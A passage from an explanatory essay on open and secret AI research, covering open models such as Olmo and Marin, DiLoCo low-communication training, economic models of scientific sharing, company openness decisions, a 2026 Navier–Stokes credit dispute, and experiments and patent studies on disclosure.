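The Olmo models come from a more conventional team and have better results. labindex, an online directory of AI laboratories, describes Olmo 2 as the first fully open model to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model OpenAI released in early 2023. GeekWire reports that the Allen Institute presented Olmo 3 as better than Marin's models and Llama 3.1. In Google's comparison, however, Marin 32B won as many head-to-head tests as Olmo 3 32B, though Olmo was clearly ahead in mathematics and coding. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo, called the models influential but "far from the frontier in performance", even among models of similar size.

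All three projects depended on outside funding. The Huang Foundation, which the head of Nvidia set up with his wife, paid for Marin's computing. The US National Science Foundation supports a newer cluster of Nvidia chips that the Allen Institute (Ai2) runs for open models. Marin's 535B run used 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Over eighty days, that comes to almost 1.5 million chip-hours, or about $3 million at the $2 per hour used earlier for Olmo's older H100s, though the real price would be higher. Companies that release open weights face similar costs. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that the American company Arcee AI spent roughly $20 million on a model with 400 billion weights, trained for 33 days on 2,048 chips.

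Paid staff can leave, too. In March 2026 the institute's chief executive and several of its researchers went to Microsoft, according to labindex. Published code stays available after staff leave. In October Ai2 released new open software for training large mixture-of-experts models.

### Pooling computers over the internet

A project that can't find a donor could try to combine computers that many people already own. The main obstacle is the speed of communication between them. In an ordinary large run, each group of chips works on different text, and the groups exchange gradients after every step to keep their copies of the model identical. The links they use inside a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while a good home or office connection carries about one.

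Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method in 2023 that makes these exchanges much rarer. They called it DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each of K sites starts with the same weights θ and takes H ordinary training steps on its own data. These are the inner steps, and they leave site i with its own weights θᵢ. The sites then work out how far they have moved on average:

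Δ = (1/K) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_K)].

In the outer step, they treat this average as if it were a gradient and update the shared weights:

θ ← θ − ηΔ.

DiLoCo also adds momentum to the outer step, much as Muon does in ordinary training. Every site then starts another round of inner steps from the new θ.

Suppose there are two sites and one weight starts at 0.50. After 500 inner steps it is 0.56 at one site and 0.48 at the other, so Δ is (−0.06 + 0.02)/2 = −0.02. If η is 0.7 and momentum is ignored, the shared weight becomes 0.514. This averaging resembles model merging, which can damage what each model has learned. In DiLoCo the sites keep training from the merged weights, which can repair some of the damage. But if H is too large, the copies diverge so much that their average is no longer useful.

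The saving is easy to calculate. A model with 10 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending that much over a one-gigabit connection takes

(20 × 8) / 1 = 160 seconds.

If a training step takes 10 seconds and an exchange takes 160, chips that exchange after every step spend 94% of their time waiting. If they exchange every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds between exchanges and wait about 3% of the time. Compressing the numbers they exchange can shorten the wait further. DiLoCo doesn't reduce the amount of computing, so the contributors still need enough chips between them to do the whole job.

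Each site also needs enough memory, because in the basic method it holds the whole model, and a model with 100 billion weights can need well over a terabyte in training. Some later systems split the model between sites. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a 107-billion-weight model this way in July 2025 over one-gigabit connections, with communication 357 times as efficient as the standard method. Over such a connection, one full exchange for a model that size would take about 29 minutes, or just under five seconds with a 357-fold saving.

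In this announcement, 0G Labs claimed to have beaten the record set by Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model that 70 contributors had trained through the Bittensor network. The two models are the largest trained over the internet by number of weights, but that number doesn't show how much training a model received. By the same rule of thumb as before, training 72 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, a sixth of Marin's 535B run. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 50 times as much, and the leading companies have trained larger models since. DiLoCo has made large runs over the internet possible, but they still use far less computation than frontier runs.

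Using strangers' computers also creates a problem of trust. A faulty or malicious contributor can send back a set of changes that looks like any other, because each set is only a long list of numbers. The organisers have to test each contribution or limit how much any one site can affect the average.

Post-training may be easier to spread across many computers, because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes using fourteen Apple computers in four countries to generate answers while a single Nvidia chip trained the model on them. The fourteen Macs were enough to keep the chip busy, and they could join, leave or crash without stopping the run.

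Pooling computers is also different from developing a model in public, because someone who lends a chip to a run may have no say in its data or architecture. 0G Labs began a public version of its own run only in March 2026, promising to release the weights and checkpoints.

### Who needs access to the cluster

Outsiders' largest contributions to Marin came in post-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a 67-billion-weight model released in October 2026, about two years after Marin began, as the first to receive substantial contributions from people outside Stanford and Open Athena. Harshit Varma and Donghyun Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, worked on coding and on agents that use a computer terminal. Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany taught the model to correct its own mistakes.

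These three worked on a model that already existed, and each could try an idea without putting the main run at risk. The Snowball team made more than 100 post-trained versions and recorded the data, code and reasoning for each. The released model descends from 14 of them. Most versions got worse on at least some tests, which would be alarming in a single pretraining run but is acceptable when the team can go back to an earlier version.

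People can contribute data, tests, small experiments and training code in the same way, since none of these requires control of the large cluster. They can also comment on a run in progress, as they did with the 32B model. But advice is much less useful if nobody has time to test it. For the 535B model, Marin planned about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve. Every week the team asked whether to launch immediately or spend another week making the software faster. A week's delay to discuss an outsider's proposal would have used almost 9% of the training time.

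The people who control the computers make the decisions about the final run. They choose the model's size to suit the chips and the deadline, decide when to launch, and respond when something breaks. Publishing the logs lets others judge those decisions and learn from them, but not take part in them. BigScience shared more of the design, but one company still had the final say.

Outsiders can come to lead the work. Larry Dial came from outside AI, set speedrun records in 2025, and by 2026 was leading the architecture and training recipe for Marin's 535B model.

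## Why rivals share results or hide them

Marin can publish its failures because openness is the project's purpose and it sells no product that a competitor could undercut. Most researchers have more to lose by sharing. Under the priority rule, whoever publishes a discovery first gets the credit, so a laboratory that shares a partial result may help a rival get the credit for the full discovery.

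Scientists share a great deal. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, cites evidence that over 90% of scientists recognise a norm of sharing their findings widely. The sociologist Robert Merton described this "communist" norm in 1942. Under it, findings belong to the community and the discoverer keeps only recognition. It is less obvious why people who want credit would follow it.

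### A race between two teams

Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, begins with a conflict of interests. Society gets a discovery sooner if competing teams pool what they know, but each team wants to make it first. Whether sharing hurts a team depends on how it changes that team's chance of doing so.

Suppose that one team makes discoveries at an average rate of 2 a year and its rival at a rate of 1. If each team's chance of success stays constant from week to week, the faster team finishes first with probability

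2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3.

If the teams share their results and both double their speed, the discovery comes sooner, but the leader's chance is 4 / (4 + 2), which is still 2/3. If sharing speeds up only the slower team, from 1 to 2, the leader's chance falls to 2 / (2 + 2), or 1/2.

Strevens also allows for the possibility that nobody succeeds, so both teams can gain from sharing. Suppose the money runs out after six months, and receiving the other team's results doubles a team's speed. The table shows each team's chance of making the discovery first and in time.

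| Who shares | Speeds (leader, follower) | Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 and 1 | 52% | 26% |
| Both | 4 and 2 | 63% | 32% |
| Only the leader | 2 and 2 | 43% | 43% |
| Only the follower | 4 and 1 | 73% | 18% |

Both teams do better if both share than if neither does. But each team improves its own chances by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Strevens concludes that self-interested scientists should be willing to sign a contract that binds all of them to share. He prefers a simple contract that requires them to share everything, because under a more balanced one somebody would have to decide what counts as an equal amount of information.

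Sharing may not speed up all AI developers equally. A small laboratory with a good training recipe could lose badly by publishing it if a competitor has ten times as many chips to run it on. *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that leaders of successful groups tend to believe they are ahead, so they would expect a contract to share results to put them at a disadvantage. The post suggests that developers could still agree to share safety research, because it should have little effect on who finishes first. That seems right for a method of testing models, but less so for a training technique that makes a model both safer and more useful.

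### Credit for each step

Heesen argues that scientists often don't need a contract to share results, because they can divide a large discovery into smaller ones and claim credit for each. In his model, several researchers work through the same stages in the same order. A researcher who completes a stage can publish it and take the credit, which lets the others move on to the next stage. She can also keep it secret to get a head start on the next stage, but a rival may then catch up and publish first.

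The choice is easiest to follow with two equally capable researchers and two stages. The stages carry credit c₁ and c₂, and the researchers complete them at rates λ₁ and λ₂. One researcher has just finished the first stage. If she publishes, she gets c₁ and has an even chance of winning the second stage, so she can expect

c₁ + c₂/2.

If she hides the result, her chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first is p = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂). In that case she takes all the credit. Otherwise her rival catches up and publishes the first stage, and they compete evenly for the second. She can therefore expect

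p(c₁ + c₂) + (1 − p)c₂/2.

The table applies these formulas to three cases, each with 100 units of credit in total.

| Credit for each stage | Difficulty | Expected credit if she publishes | If she hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | Equal | 75 | 62.5 |
| 50 and 50 | Second stage three times as quick | 75 | 81.25 |
| 10 and 90 | Equal | 55 | 72.5 |

Researchers do better to publish when each stage earns credit in proportion to its difficulty, and to hide their results when the last stage is easy relative to its credit or earns most of the credit. The second row has the same proportions as one of Heesen's examples, in which both researchers end up hiding their results.

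His general condition is that for every researcher i, and for any stage j that comes before another stage j′,

cⱼλᵢⱼ ≥ cⱼ′λᵢⱼ′.

Since 1/λ is the expected time a stage takes, cλ is the credit it earns per unit of expected work. The condition therefore requires early stages to earn at least as much credit for the work as later ones. Heesen proves that when the condition holds, rational credit-seekers will publish every stage they complete, regardless of how many rivals there are or how much their abilities differ.

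Publishing a result can still help a rival reach a bigger one first. The physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser, and another researcher then built the first working laser. Heesen thinks he beat them at least partly because their paper spurred other teams on.

His explanation also covers only results big enough to publish. Strevens objected that raw data, experimental methods and half-formed hypotheses would stay hidden, and these are much of what open development is supposed to reveal. Heesen agrees that scientists share far less of this material, and suggests giving them credit for it. The NanoGPT speedrun gives similar credit, listing a contributor who saves half a second in its public records. Polymath gave a weaker form of credit, since its public comments showed who had first suggested an idea.

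In commercial AI, most of the reward may come at the end, much as in the last row of the table. A company earns little directly from a paper about a better optimiser, but it can earn a great deal from the model it trains with one. Similarly, in models described by the economics site VoxEU, scientists talk less about their work at conferences and in working papers when the prize for solving a problem is larger. However, an AI company's researchers may be more willing to publish than their employer is, because a paper can help them get their next job even if it earns the company nothing.

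### What a company gains by giving research away

Bright and Heesen suggest in *To Be Scientific Is To Be Communist* that the norm of sharing distinguishes science from commercial research. AI companies have nevertheless published a lot, and Bostrom collected several reasons other than generosity why a company might do so.

One reason companies share their research is to recruit. Researchers, especially young and talented ones, want to build a reputation among their peers, so they prefer employers that let them publish. Another reason is to keep up with the field, since a company that does original research develops the skills to understand and use other people's. A company may also sell something that becomes more valuable when the research is free. Bostrom's example is a software firm that gives away a program and charges for technical support, which it can provide better than anyone else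 because it wrote the program. Copying also takes time, so a company can profit from an idea for a while after publishing it.

Bostrom weighed this against an argument that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Monopoly profits make products more expensive today, but the prospect of earning them gives companies a reason to invest in new products. If every competitor could copy a result at once, fewer companies might pay for the research. But openness also avoids some duplicated work and negotiations over patents, so Bostrom doubted that anyone could say in general whether requiring openness would speed up progress or slow it down.

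Bostrom was more optimistic about a single laboratory that chose to be more open than its commercial interests required, because its choice would not take away other companies' profits the way a general rule might. Even then, free research could in theory crowd out so much private research that growth fell, as the economist Gilles Saint-Paul had shown. Bostrom thought openness was more likely to help when the research was theoretical than when it produced a direct competitor to a commercial product. A downloadable chatbot model is much closer to such a competitor than the algorithms he had in mind.

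### OpenAI and Meta change course

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015 and announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Recruiting was part of the reason. In January 2016 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email to colleagues, including Elon Musk, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". The email, which OpenAI published in 2024 during a legal dispute with Musk, is unusually direct evidence for one of Bostrom's reasons.

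OpenAI became less open over several years. In 2019 it delayed the release of the largest GPT-2 model, citing the risk of misuse, and set up a company that could take investors' money. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a service. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, data and training method, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, but the timing fits Heesen's model, since OpenAI shared less as the finished product became more valuable.

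In August 2025 OpenAI partly reversed course by releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written in January that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. That was less than two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. OpenAI did not publish the training data for gpt-oss, and two days after the release it launched the more capable GPT-5 only through its own services. Developers could already download good models from other companies, so OpenAI gave up much less by releasing gpt-oss than it would have by releasing the weights of GPT-5.

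Meta had different incentives because it earned its money from advertising. It released the first Llama model to researchers in February 2023 and allowed commercial use of Llama 2 that July. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business. He wanted other companies to build tools around Llama, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system. He had also told investors that open source helped Meta recruit. But companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out, including Meta's largest rivals, needed a separate licence.

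Zuckerberg had said in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the economics of open release would be trickier if the model itself became more of the product. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI laboratory, without publishing the weights. Schumpeter's argument would lead us to expect this from a company that had begun to spend far more on its models and wanted a return. Other possible explanations include concern about misuse and disappointment with how little Meta had gained from Llama.

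Chinese laboratories became the main source of strong open-weight models as these American companies held back their best ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing quickly, and that openness earns respect and attracts talented people. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and sells cloud computing that customers can run them on. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets most people use the model freely but requires large hosting companies to negotiate, so Moonshot can charge the businesses most likely to compete with its own service.

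A newcomer also has less to lose by giving its model away, because it has few paying customers at first. Open weights also let foreign companies that don't want to send their data to China run the model on their own machines. If this explains much of why Chinese companies release their weights, those companies may become more secretive as they catch up. In one early sign of this, Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model, private in September 2025.

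### Giving up control of PyTorch

A company can release code or weights and keep control of the project. Meta developed PyTorch, its AI toolkit, as open-source software for years while controlling its direction. In September 2022 it transferred PyTorch to a new foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation, with several other technology companies on the governing board. The code was free before and after the transfer, so comparing the two periods helps separate the effect of shared control from the effect of free access.

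Yue and Nagle (2024) found in *Igniting Innovation* that Meta contributed less to PyTorch after the transfer, while outside companies contributed more. The increase came from companies that make complementary products, especially chipmakers. Companies that mainly use PyTorch to build their own applications did not contribute noticeably more.

Chip makers had the most to fear from Meta's control of PyTorch. A company that assigns engineers to make the toolkit run well on its chips may lose that investment if the toolkit's owner later favours another chip. A seat on the board makes this less likely. Application developers had less to fear because they can use the toolkit whoever runs it.

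A company in Meta's position that hands over control therefore gets more help from others but has less say in the result. If its own engineers then do less, the project may not gain much overall. Companies may also be more willing to hand over a toolkit than a model, because a toolkit makes Meta's other products cheaper to build and outsiders can edit the toolkit's code.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

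A dispute in September 2026 showed what can happen when news of unfinished work reaches a competitor. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prizes is for settling whether they can "blow up", meaning that a smooth start leads to infinite speeds.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem as a personal collaboration. They first spent months strengthening earlier results on related equations. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, by 15 August they had a proof that the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, can blow up under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster said they then wanted to turn the AI-generated proof into a readable paper.

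The two sides agree on how OpenAI got involved. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and it set teams of AI agents to work on all the open ones. The agents solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force, so the company moved more of them to Navier–Stokes. About 88 hours after the start, roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their Euler result on 7 September, and OpenAI published its proof the next day.

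The method made Buckmaster suspicious. He said that he and Alpöge had quietly chosen the approach with an outside force, that he knew of almost nobody else working on it, and that a model would be unlikely to find it within days from the problem statement alone. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and said he got no answer. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

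OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It first said that "de-identified data" from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training, according to a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the August breakthrough, but Buckmaster says the project had been running for most of a year.

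They also disagree about what happened in private. Buckmaster said that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had twice asked to remove Alpöge as an author and asked why Buckmaster would "ruin" his career by going public. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never wanted to take Alpöge's name off the pair's own work, but was concerned about an Anthropic employee becoming an author of OpenAI's proof. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career.

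The shared method is weak evidence of copying, because both sides could have found it in published research. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one from Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind his own work. OpenAI's agents could read a saved copy of the internet, and the company had assigned groups to every version of the problem, including those with an outside force. TNW points out that the agents' logs and the data terms on the pair's Codex accounts would be better evidence.

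A rumour was enough to start a rival effort that finished in days, even if OpenAI's denial is entirely correct. Tao (2026), writing on the day of OpenAI's announcement, argued that promising problems are now the scarce resource in mathematics, because AI can do so much of the work once somebody has identified one. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions and that this would seriously damage the field in the long term.

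Tao's argument closely fits Heesen's model. AI has made the last stage much faster for anyone with enough computing power, but most of the credit still goes to whoever completes it, so researchers have more reason to hide the early stages. Publishing the Euler proof in August would have secured the pair credit for that result, which OpenAI recognised as theirs anyway. It would also have shown every competitor that the larger problem might be within reach.

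Researchers who want to keep unfinished work private can't rely much on the law. In *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, Im (2026) explains that copyright protects a proof's wording but not its ideas. Trade secret law may not apply if a court decides that a researcher gave up secrecy by typing the work into a company's AI tool. The tool's terms of service might offer some protection, but the company writes them and may reserve the right to keep what users enter.

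AI companies also hold back results, sometimes for reasons other than staying ahead. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but did not publish the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists first wanted to be convinced that it was correct, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mathematicians at a meeting in London that month complained that such secrecy makes errors more likely, because fewer people can look for them.

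Fear of being overtaken can also make people publish sooner. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in *אחרי סערת OpenAI* that they released it before they had finished editing because they worried other researchers would get there first.

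## What experiments show about early sharing and secrecy

The Navier–Stokes dispute shows how researchers behave when they think a rival is close, but not whether sharing partial results helps people solve a problem. Testing this requires giving similar groups the same problem and changing only the rule about sharing. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, did this with 733 people. They compared final disclosure, the usual practice in science, with intermediate disclosure, in which people share results while they are still working.

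### A contest with three rules for sharing

The experiment ran for two weeks on TopCoder, a website that hosts programming contests. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem. Contestants had to write a program to identify which gene segments had combined to form each of 100,000 genetic sequences. TopCoder's system ran every submitted program and scored it for accuracy and speed.

Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the 733 people by their record in earlier contests, divided the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one person from each set to each group, so the groups had almost the same mix of skill. In the early-sharing group, everyone could see the full code and score of every program as soon as its author submitted it. People in the late-sharing group could see one another's scores throughout, but no code until the contest ended. A mixed group followed the late-sharing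 rule for the first week and the early-sharing rule for the second.

Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. Under late sharing, the five best programs won $500, $250, $125, $75 and $50. Under early sharing, these prizes were half as large, and the other $500 went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

| | Early sharing | Mixed | Late sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 244 | 244 | 245 |
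| People who submitted a program | 33 | 43 | 46 |
| Programs submitted | 99 | 236 | 319 |
| Distinct approaches | 19 | 25 | 27 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 100 | 83 | 71 |
| Score that the top tenth reached | 94 | 61 | 47 |
| Median final score | 11 | 24 | 13 |

Early sharing produced the best program by a wide margin, and with less work. Early-sharing entrants reported spending an average of 10.0 hours each, compared with 14.1 for late-sharing entrants. About 40% of entrants did not report their hours. If they worked similar hours to those who did, the early-sharing group worked a total of about 330 hours and the late-sharing group about 650. Contestants made heavy use of one another's code. Of the 33 early-sharing entrants, 30 opened other people's programs, looking at an average of 34 each. According to the legal review site Jotwell, the best programs in the contest significantly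 outperformed the medical school's own.

The advantage of early sharing was concentrated among the top scores. The median entrant scored slightly lower under early sharing than under late sharing, despite being able to read good code. That would be a drawback for a project that hoped to train its contributors, but it hardly matters to a medical school that needs one good program.

It is less clear why people worked less. Early sharing may have discouraged them because a rival could copy their work at once, but the top prizes were also smaller, and people could learn what worked by reading code instead of submitting their own. The drop in entrants from 46 to 33 is uncertain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine, though Boudreau and Lakhani report that the difference is clearer when they account for skill. Submissions fell much more, from about seven per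 entrant to three.

To measure variety, three experts recorded which of ten basic techniques each program used, and Boudreau and Lakhani counted each combination as one approach. Late sharing produced 27 approaches and early sharing 19. But 319 programs would usually contain more combinations than 99, even if nobody copied anyone. The early-sharing group in fact produced one approach for every five programs, while the late-sharing group produced one for every twelve. Better evidence that early sharing narrowed the search comes from the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration:

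H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is the share of programs that used a particular approach. Ten equally popular approaches would give an H of 0.10, and the figure rises as people crowd into fewer of them. It was 0.149 under early sharing and 0.099 under late sharing. A small number of programs raises H slightly by chance, but by too little to explain this gap.

The experiment's main weakness is that Boudreau and Lakhani tried each rule only once. Contestants in a group influenced one another, so the group's best score is a single observation. One exceptional programmer, or one early idea that everybody copied, could have changed it. The mixed group's results are somewhat reassuring, since they fell between those of the other two groups on entrants, submissions, approaches and best score.

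The late-sharing rule was also milder than real secrecy, although Boudreau and Lakhani called it "closed secrecy" in an earlier version of the paper. A contestant who saw a rival's score jump knew that a better method existed, something competing laboratories often don't know.

### Does late sharing suit problems without a known solution?

The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy, suggests in its summary of Boudreau and Lakhani that early sharing is likely to be more useful when researchers already know an effective solution, and that late sharing could work better when they don't. Applied to AI, this advice would favour improving existing models in public and looking for entirely new kinds of AI in private.

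The contest directly supports only the part of the rule about known solutions. It used one problem, which biologists had worked on in some form since at least 1990, and a computer could score every attempt. To test the whole rule, researchers would also have to run both sharing rules on a problem with no workable approach. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the better results under early sharing may not hold elsewhere. They suggest that late sharing may suit problems where variety is valuable, but they did not measure this.

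The suggestion is plausible. Suppose nobody knows which approach will work, and each has an independent 5% chance. The probability that at least one of n approaches succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each approach independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75% for the late-sharing group's 27 approaches and 62% for the early-sharing group's 19. But people who can see one another's failures may choose their next approach more wisely. If this raised each approach's chance from 5% to just over 7%, 19 approaches would do as well as 27. Whether the rule holds therefore depends on how much people learn from failed attempts, which a contest with a known solution can't establish.

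Working apart doesn't guarantee variety either. When Prime Intellect gave AI agents the speedrun without internet access, almost all of them found the same winning ideas. People may also have less reason to crowd around one approach when a problem is unsolved. The contestants could copy whichever code had the highest score, but people working without a score might spread out or follow whoever was most famous. The first Polymath project started in public with neither a working method nor a score and succeeded, although several later ones stalled.

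The mixed rule may be a useful compromise. The group using it kept most of the variety of late sharing, with 25 approaches, and its best program beat the late-sharing group's best. A research team could give several small groups time to develop their own ideas before sharing them. This would also fit the evidence that people form ideas best in close contact.

High costs strengthen the case for early sharing in AI. If each attempt had cost $5,000, the figure used earlier for checking an architecture idea, the early-sharing group's 220 fewer attempts would have saved $1.1 million. But the contestants competed for a few hundred dollars and had to follow the sharing rule. An AI company can refuse to share, and the models of Strevens and Heesen show why it often will when the final prize is large. The result therefore applies well to the NanoGPT speedrun, another contest with early sharing, but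 much less to a race to build the best commercial model.

### Earlier patents, restricted genes and engineered mice

Economists have found evidence with higher stakes in natural experiments, where a law or a company's decision opened up some inventions but not similar ones. A 1999 law, for example, required the American patent office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, beginning with those filed in November 2000. Previously, inventors could keep an application secret until the office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. Inventors who gave up patent protection abroad could opt out of early publication.

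Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 American applications, each with a European "twin" for the same invention. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so a change that affected only the American twins was probably due to the law. Over ten years, later patents cited the American twins 14.7% more. Patents that had been very similar became less so, which suggests companies duplicated less work. Companies whose inventions became public about 16 months sooner because of the law raised their research spending by 4%.

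These results count against a prediction by 26 Nobel laureates, who told the US Senate that early publication would stifle new inventions, as Hegde and colleagues recount. In *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, Baruffaldi and Simeth used the date the law took effect to compare applications, and also found that citations rose. In *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, Hegde and Luo (2018) found that companies licensed biomedical inventions about ten months sooner.

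All of this evidence concerns finished inventions, so it supports publishing completed work sooner rather than sharing work in progress. The closest parallel in AI would be a company that described its models in full when it released them instead of years later. The inventors also had some protection, because they had already secured a filing date and, once they received a patent, could seek royalties from anyone who had used the invention since publication. An AI company that publishes its training recipe has less protection, because a competitor could use the same data mixture without anyone finding out.

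The sequencing of the human genome provides evidence about restrictions on use. In one of the largest examples of early sharing in science, the public Human Genome Project required its laboratories to post new sequences online within 24 hours. More than a thousand scientists took part, and Boudreau and Lakhani note that they accepted this rule in return for stable funding. A private company, Celera, began its own sequencing effort in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's data, but companies had to pay for it and negotiate a licence for any product based on it. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project also sequenced it, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

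Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes Celera had held with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, the Celera genes averaged 1.2 publications about their links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Celera's genes might have been less promising, so Williams also compared the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, and genes Celera had held for longer and shorter periods. Overall, the restrictions appeared to reduce later research and product development by 20 to 30%, even though everyone knew they would soon end.

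The public would not necessarily have been better off without Celera. The prospect of selling data may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, even though the restrictions held back work on some genes. After the company announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and promised an early draft, and many observers credited the competition.

Celera's terms were more like Kimi K3's licence than like secrecy, since people could see the data but some had to negotiate before using it commercially. The study suggests that such terms can discourage new products even when the files are public. The effect may be smaller for AI, because a developer who dislikes one model's licence can often choose another model, while a scientist studying a particular gene has no substitute for it.

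Williams also describes a study by Fiona Murray and colleagues (2008) of genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont held rights over some kinds of these mice, which limited how scientists could use them. After the restrictions ended, citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to citations to papers on other mice. Murray and colleagues also found signs that the restrictions had reduced the variety of research.

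Openness reduced variety in the contest but increased it in the mouse research. The difference may lie in what people shared and what they wanted to do with it. The contestants all had the same goal and could read one another's attempts, so many of them followed the leader's approach. Scientists with easier access to a mouse could each use it to study a different question. If AI works the same way, releasing model weights or training code should widen the range of research, while sharing every step towards a single benchmark could narrow it.

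### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The US government imposed much stricter secrecy during the Second World War. From 1940 the patent office could order applicants not to disclose an invention, and it withheld the patent for as long as the order lasted. Applicants who disobeyed risked a fine, prison and the loss of their patent rights. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering technologies such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all the orders still in force.

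*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used the mass cancellation to measure the effect of secrecy, since an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and filing year, then checked how the difference changed over the war. Among inventors not working for the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited later. The gap came mostly from citations by inventions that followed within a few years, so the secret work seems to have re-entered circulation after the war.

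Gross found no such effect among the research office's contractors or in the full sample. Contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so useful information may still have reached the people most likely to build on it. If so, a laboratory may be able to avoid some of the drawbacks of secrecy by sharing within a trusted group.

Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Companies that received many secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. The orders did keep information from spreading. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that their use in books and other patents jumped only in 1945.

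The orders blocked patents and sales as well as disclosure, so Gross can't say how much of the damage came from secrecy alone. An AI company that keeps its methods private suffers less, because it chooses what to hide and can still sell the resulting model. The study is therefore a better guide to what might happen to AI companies, especially smaller ones, if a government ordered them to keep their research secret.

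### The criticism that secret programmes lose

Patent citations show whether people build on an invention, but not whether the work was good. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz, who had run a large industrial research laboratory, thought that secrecy makes research worse. Kantrowitz (1989) took the title *The Weapon of Openness* from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. During the Second World War, Bohr had feared that competing secret programmes would lead to a nuclear arms race, according to The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb*.

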